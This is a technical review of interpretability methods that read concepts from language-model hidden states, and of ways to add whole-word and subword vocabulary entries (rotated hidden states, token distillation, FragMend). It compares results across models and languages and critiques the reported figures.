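Preparing Template Lens takes 7.68 million passages, 200 for each of its 38,400 entries. Once prepared, it is about eight times faster than Concept Lens, which derives new vectors for every question. Template Lens suits repeated searches for a known set of concepts, while Concept Lens suits a few open-ended ones. Gong, Huang and Wang based the Oracle Lens estimate on scaled-up trial runs, not on Anthropic's own accounts.

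### Missing candidates and uncertain targets

Concept Lens can find a concept only if it is among the proposed candidates. With the J-lens, the expected concept was among them for only 30% to 56% of the questions, and with the R-lens for 43% to 76%. First tokens from the lens don't always improve the proposals. When Qwen3.6-27B proposed concepts directly from the question, the expected one appeared 61.7% of the time, compared with 43.0% when it started from R-lens tokens. Combining both lists would improve coverage, although the additional candidates would compete for the top ranks.

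The method may also fail to find a concept because the model never represented it. Gong, Huang and Wang acknowledge that their questions don't guarantee that a model represents the expected concept. A person may need to think of a black hole to get from trapped light to "event horizon", but a model could have learned to associate the two directly, and a correct answer doesn't rule this out. The success rates therefore depend on both how often a model represents the expected concept and how often the method detects it, and the questions alone can't separate these two factors.

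How often the concept can be read also depends on the question's wording. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the questions in three ways, each ending with a request for only the answer. On these, Concept Lens with the J-lens found the expected concept in 31% to 43% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% to 56% in Gemma-3-12B. In Qwen3-14B, the rate was at most 4.2%, compared with 31.5% on the full set in its original wording. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the concept under the new wording. The concept could also be present before the position they read, since the new questions end with an instruction instead of the description. Reading every position of the rewritten questions, or removing the concept's direction at those positions and checking whether the answer changes, would help distinguish these explanations.

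Outside such benchmarks, there is often no expected concept to check against. In one example, Gong, Huang and Wang gave Llama-3.1-8B the same phrase in a sarcastic and a sincere conversation. "Humour or irony" ranked third in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one, although the model's replies were similar. This large contrast is useful because both readings use the same phrase and candidate. However, the researchers chose the example, and it doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on ordinary conversations.

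## Adding whole words to the vocabulary

If the state at "appiness" stands for "unhappiness", a model should be able to use that one vector in place of the three tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding such states to Llama-2-7B as new vocabulary entries. Each entry needs an input vector, which represents the word when it appears in the input, and an output vector, which determines the word's score when the model predicts the next token. An entry can therefore work as input but fail as output. Adding whole words can also reduce computation, because the same text takes fewer tokens.

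### From a hidden state to a vocabulary entry

For each multi-token word, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Feed the model the word four times in a row and save the last subword's state at every layer. In preliminary tests this worked better than a single copy, possibly because a token's position affects its state.
2. Apply the repetition test to the saved states and keep the one from the earliest layer that yields the whole word. If no layer does, leave the word out.
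3. Rotate the state into the space of the input embeddings to get the input vector, and into the space of the unembedding vectors to get the output vector.

The rotations are needed because a state from layer 5 uses different coordinates from an embedding. Kaplan and colleagues fit one pair per layer by Procrustes analysis, the method that Peng and colleagues applied to summed subwords, using only the tokens $t$ of the original vocabulary $V$:

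$$T_{l,E} = \underset{T^\top T = I}{\arg\min} \sum_{t \in V} \|T h^l(t) - e_t\|^2, \qquad T_{l,U} = \underset{T^\top T = I}{\arg\min} \sum_{t \in V} \|T h^l(t) - u_t\|^2$$

Here $h^l(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, $e_t$ its input embedding and $u_t$ its unembedding vector. The method divides each vector by its root mean square before the rotation and scales the result to the typical size of existing entries. Every new word from the same layer gets the same rotation, which was fitted without any of the new words, so differences between new entries must come from the hidden states.

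On their project page, Kaplan and colleagues add a refinement step that changes a rotated vector $\hat e$ to $\hat e + W_E \hat e$. They train $W_E$ and a matching matrix for the output side in a short run, keeping the rest of the model frozen. In the paper, they describe the method as requiring no finetuning.

### Tokens saved

Suppose that every word except the last in "She could not hide her unhappiness" is a single token. The sentence then takes eight tokens, three of them for "unhappiness". With the whole word in the vocabulary it takes six, and the saving is

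$$1 - \frac{\text{tokens with the new vocabulary}}{\text{tokens with the old one}} = 1 - \frac{6}{8} = 25\%$$

The tokenizer applies the new entry to any text the model reads, so this saving is guaranteed for input. When the model writes the sentence, it saves two steps only if it generates the new entry after "her". If it generates "un" instead, it still has to generate "h" and "appiness".

The saving over a whole text is smaller, since most English words are single tokens already. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

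| Text | Words tried | Words added | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 14,100 | 10,100 | 10.5% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 9,500 | 5,400 | 13.5% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 4,400 | 700 | 14.5% |

Only 700 Arabic words passed the repetition test, but they saved the most because each occurred at least 50 times. Kaplan and colleagues took the words from the same test text they used to measure the savings, so the savings would probably be smaller on new text. This matters most for WikiText-103, where a word had to occur only once to be tried.

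A larger vocabulary also makes each step slightly slower. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) reports that adding 30,000 tokens to the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model made each pass take 1% longer. The model needed 20% fewer tokens for e-commerce text, and the expected speedup on such tasks averaged 8%.

### Reading with the new entries

To test the input vectors, Kaplan and colleagues added 4,300 words from the WikiText-103 test set and replaced each occurrence with the word's new entry. They then measured how often Llama-2-7B's top prediction was correct for tokens of the original vocabulary. Perplexity depends on the vocabulary, so comparing it would not have been fair.

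| Input vector for the new words | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (original subwords) | 57.7% |
| Embedding of the last subword | 54.5% |
| Hidden state, unchanged | 53.5% |
| Hidden state, rotated | 56.7% |

The unchanged state did worse than the embedding of the last subword, even though the model could write out the word from that state when prompted to repeat it. So being able to decode a word from a state doesn't guarantee that the state will work as an input.

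The rotated state performed much better, though by this measure performance still fell by one point, whereas the paper's introduction says that it "even slightly improves". Representing "unhappiness" by the embedding of "appiness" discards "un" and "h", yet doing this for all 4,300 words lowered performance by only 3.2 points. Many of the predicted tokens probably depend little on the replaced words. Scoring only the tokens right after a new word would show more clearly how much of the word the rotated state preserves.

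The accuracy test used 4,300 new words and the length test used 10,100, so the results don't show that a 10.5% reduction in length lowers accuracy by one point.

### Writing with the new entries

An output vector faces a harder test. When a model reads a new entry, the text has already supplied the word, and all 32 layers can still work on the vector. When it writes, it has read only "She could not hide her", and no layers remain. The score of the new word $w$ is

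$$\text{logit}(w) = \text{LN}(h^{L}_{\text{her}})\, u_w$$

For the model to predict "unhappiness" as a single token after "her", its final state at "her" must already point towards a whole-word output vector that played no part in its training. Success would mean that the prediction contains information about the whole word, not just "un". Success with the input vector shows only that the model can interpret the word after reading it.

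With both vectors added, the model's top prediction was the new entry in 19.5% of the places where the word belonged. The original model's top prediction was the word's first subword in 47.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because "un" is a correct start for "unhappiness", "unrest" and many other words, while the new entry is correct for only one. A fairer baseline would be how often the original model predicts all of the word's subwords correctly.

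Kaplan and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which counts a first place as 1, a second place as 1/2 and a tenth place as 1/10. The new entries scored 0.598 and the first subwords 0.556, from which they conclude that the model ranks the new entries higher on average. The arithmetic makes this doubtful. If 19.5% of the words rank first, the other 80.5% can contribute at most 1/2 each, so the maximum is

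$$0.195 + 0.805 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5975$$

The reported score equals this maximum, which would require all the remaining words to rank exactly second among more than 36,000 entries. The ranking may instead have included only two candidates, the new entry and the first subword. In that case, the new entry ranked below the first subword four times out of five.

In 7.1% of examples, the new entry ranked first even though the original model had not ranked the word's first subword first, which is better evidence of whole-word information. The new entries also rarely displaced correct predictions, since accuracy on the original tokens stayed at 56.7%. However, the output vector for "unhappiness" may resemble the one for "un" and therefore get a similar score. Adding both "unhappiness" and "unrest" and checking that each outranks the other in its own contexts would test this.

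### Averaging the subwords instead

The usual shortcut for giving a new word an embedding is to average the embeddings of its subwords. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) argue in *Token Distillation* that this misses most of the meaning of a word such as "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able", none of which relates to taste. A model constructs the word's meaning in its attention and MLP layers, and averaging the embeddings makes no use of those layers.

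Their alternative searches for the input vector that best imitates the original subwords. They run the model on short texts containing the word, once with its subwords and once with a single vector $e$, and compare the states at later positions:

$$e^* = \underset{e}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{j}\ \big\|h_j^{l}(e) - h_j^{l}(\text{subwords})\big\|^2\Big]$$

The mean covers tokens that come after the word and can attend to it. Training changes only $e$. With at most 25 texts per word, one GPU can process 2,500 words in under ten minutes.

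Dobler and colleagues added frequent biomedical words to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on medical benchmark questions and asked them to define the new words, with Llama-3.3-70B judging the definitions:

| Input vector | Benchmark score | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original subwords) | 66.5% | 95.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 0.1% |
| Average of subwords | 60.8% | 18.6% |
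| Trained on next-token prediction | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Distilled | 64.6% | 74.4% |
| Distilled, plus scaled next-token training | 64.7% | 83.3% |

Random vectors lowered the benchmark score by only nine points but left the model almost unable to define words correctly. Benchmarks can therefore miss a nearly complete loss of a word's meaning, and the accuracy test on WikiText-103 may miss it too.

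The average for plain distillation includes one complete failure, on Llama-3.2-3B. That model has tied embeddings, so the new input vectors also served as output vectors. One of them grew so large that the model kept generating its token. Adding next-token training to the objective prevented this.

Distillation shows that one input vector can carry most of the information a model needs to define a word. An optimizer found this vector, so the result doesn't show that the model forms it on its own. Distillation also can't produce output vectors, because the original model has no score for the new word to copy. Dobler and colleagues suggest learning output vectors through next-token prediction.

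The gap to the original subwords is wider for names and for phrases such as "spill the beans". The models correctly defined 90.0% of these from the original subwords, but at most 66.6% from distilled vectors and 6.7% from averages.

### Prefixes before whole words

Mehta and colleagues extend the procedure of Kaplan and colleagues to pieces of words. For a word with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, they consider every run $t_{i:j}$ of neighbouring tokens. They insert the state at the run's last token into a prompt such as "In English: X, X, X," translated into the language being tested. The run passes if the output $y_j^l$ begins with it for at least one layer:

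$$S_{i:j} = \bigvee_{l=1}^{L} \text{Match}\big(y_j^{l},\ t_{i:j}\big)$$

The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or". In languages from English to Gujarati, prefixes tended to pass at earlier layers than full words. For example, "Lay" passes before "Layla". Mehta and colleagues infer that models build words by merging progressively larger pieces.

The order alone is weak evidence that "Lay" is a step towards "Layla". Longer sequences take more layers to join anyway, as Busigin and Pinter's patching showed, so "Lay" could become readable sooner without contributing to "Layla". The matching rule is also lenient and would count an output of "Layer" as a success because it begins with "Lay". One could test whether the prefix is an intermediate step by replacing the state at "ay" just after "Lay" becomes readable and checking whether "Layla" still emerges at "la".

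### Choosing subwords and their starting vectors

A new entry is more useful when it is a piece of a word, because several words can share it. If "unh" were an entry, the example sentence would take seven tokens. With a corpus of only 1,000 text sequences, Mehta and colleagues' version of this method, FragMend, added two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method.

A piece that occurs in several words, such as "the" in "they" and "either", has several hidden states. FragMend uses the state from the occurrence that passes at the earliest layer, which usually worked better than averaging all the states. A state from the complete word takes precedence where there is one, so FragMend uses the word "cat" over the "cat" in "caterpillar".

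The most important rule excludes pieces shorter than three characters. In common software, added entries take priority over the tokenizer's own merges, which can make a split worse. Mehta and colleagues give the example of "development", which a tokenizer may split into "deve", "lop" and "ment". After someone adds "elop", the tokenizer produces "de", "v", "elop" and "ment", which is four tokens instead of three. In Gujarati, the length rule raised reading-comprehension accuracy from 55.0% to 68.2%.

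*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a tokenizer design that should avoid this conflict. The design keeps the existing merges and appends new ones, so every new token is a combination of old tokens. Each new token's starting vector comes from those old tokens.

### Languages that tokenizers split heavily

The potential savings are largest outside the Latin script. The tokenizer of Qwen3-30B-A3B needs almost ten times as many tokens for Odia as for the same text in English. Mehta and colleagues expanded this model's vocabulary separately for fourteen languages and then trained the new vectors on text in each language, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Their results therefore compare starting points for training, not untouched hidden states. These are the scores on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question:

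| Language | Tokens relative to English | Original | Whole words added | FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.5 | 80.9% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Gujarati | 6.8 | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Burmese | 9.0 | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% |
| Odia | 9.8 | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

Mehta and colleagues describe FragMend's additional losses as minor and say that the extra savings in Gujarati and Hindi don't reduce performance. That is about right for topic classification, where Gujarati scored 83.9 with FragMend and 84.5 with whole words. It doesn't hold for reading comprehension, where Gujarati lost another six points and Burmese another eleven. A model can often identify a topic from a few clear words, but answering questions about a passage depends more on the exact meaning of each word.

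For the same set of new words, starting from rotated hidden states beat averaging in most of the non-Latin-script languages, by around 20 points in several. Averaging did best in Latin-script languages, probably because Latin-script subwords are often meaningful, while tokenizers break words in heavily split scripts into fragments, sometimes single bytes, that carry little information about the word.

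Entries that passed the repetition test gave a better balance of savings and accuracy than entries chosen by frequency, even when both started from averages. This is evidence that the test measures which words a model recognizes.

The advantage over averaging largely disappears when the model writes. Mehta and colleagues had the models translate from English and scored the results by their overlap with a reference translation:

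| Language | Original score | Change with hidden states | Change with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 45.8 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Hindi | 49.7 | −4.4 | −4.3 |
| Gujarati | 41.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Odia | 38.0 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| Burmese | 31.4 | −2.9 | −2.5 |

They consider such scores unreliable because a good translation can use different words from the reference. A language model used as a judge also rated the averages better in Odia and Burmese, but its ratings agreed poorly with those of human experts in a Gujarati trial.

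The models also used the new entries less than they could have. FragMend's Hindi translations took 12.4% fewer tokens than they would have with the old vocabulary, but they would have taken 37.6% fewer if the models had used the new entries wherever they fit. Translation still became about 15% faster, from 9.3 to 7.9 seconds per text. Similarly, in the English results from Llama-2-7B, the new entries worked much better as input than as output.

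### Where the method fails

The whole-word method skips words that never decode. Rare words and words in poorly supported languages would benefit most from shorter sequences, but they fail most often. In the low-resource languages that Mehta and colleagues studied, at least a third of the candidates failed, and entries for languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support performed badly. Distillation has the same limit because it copies the original model's behaviour. An early-layer score like the one Busigin and Pinter used to predict failed joins might screen out such words with less compute than the repetition test, which has to run at every layer.

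Dobler and colleagues found that distillation works less well for short subwords that many words share, such as "ed" or "fer". These have no stable meaning, so the best vector in one word may be wrong in another. FragMend chooses the vector from the earliest state, but this doesn't make it suitable for the other words.

**Words whose meaning depends on context.** "Tender" usually means soft, but in finance it means an offer to buy. Dobler and colleagues warn that a vector distilled from financial texts will lean towards the second sense, which helps in financial applications but hurts elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues take their states from the word repeated on its own, outside any sentence, so the vector probably reflects the model's default sense. Ordinary single-token words are ambiguous too, and later layers resolve them from the surrounding text. A new entry is harder to interpret correctly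 than these words only if its vector favours one sense too strongly for later layers to correct. Researchers could check this by testing each entry in sentences that cover all of its senses.
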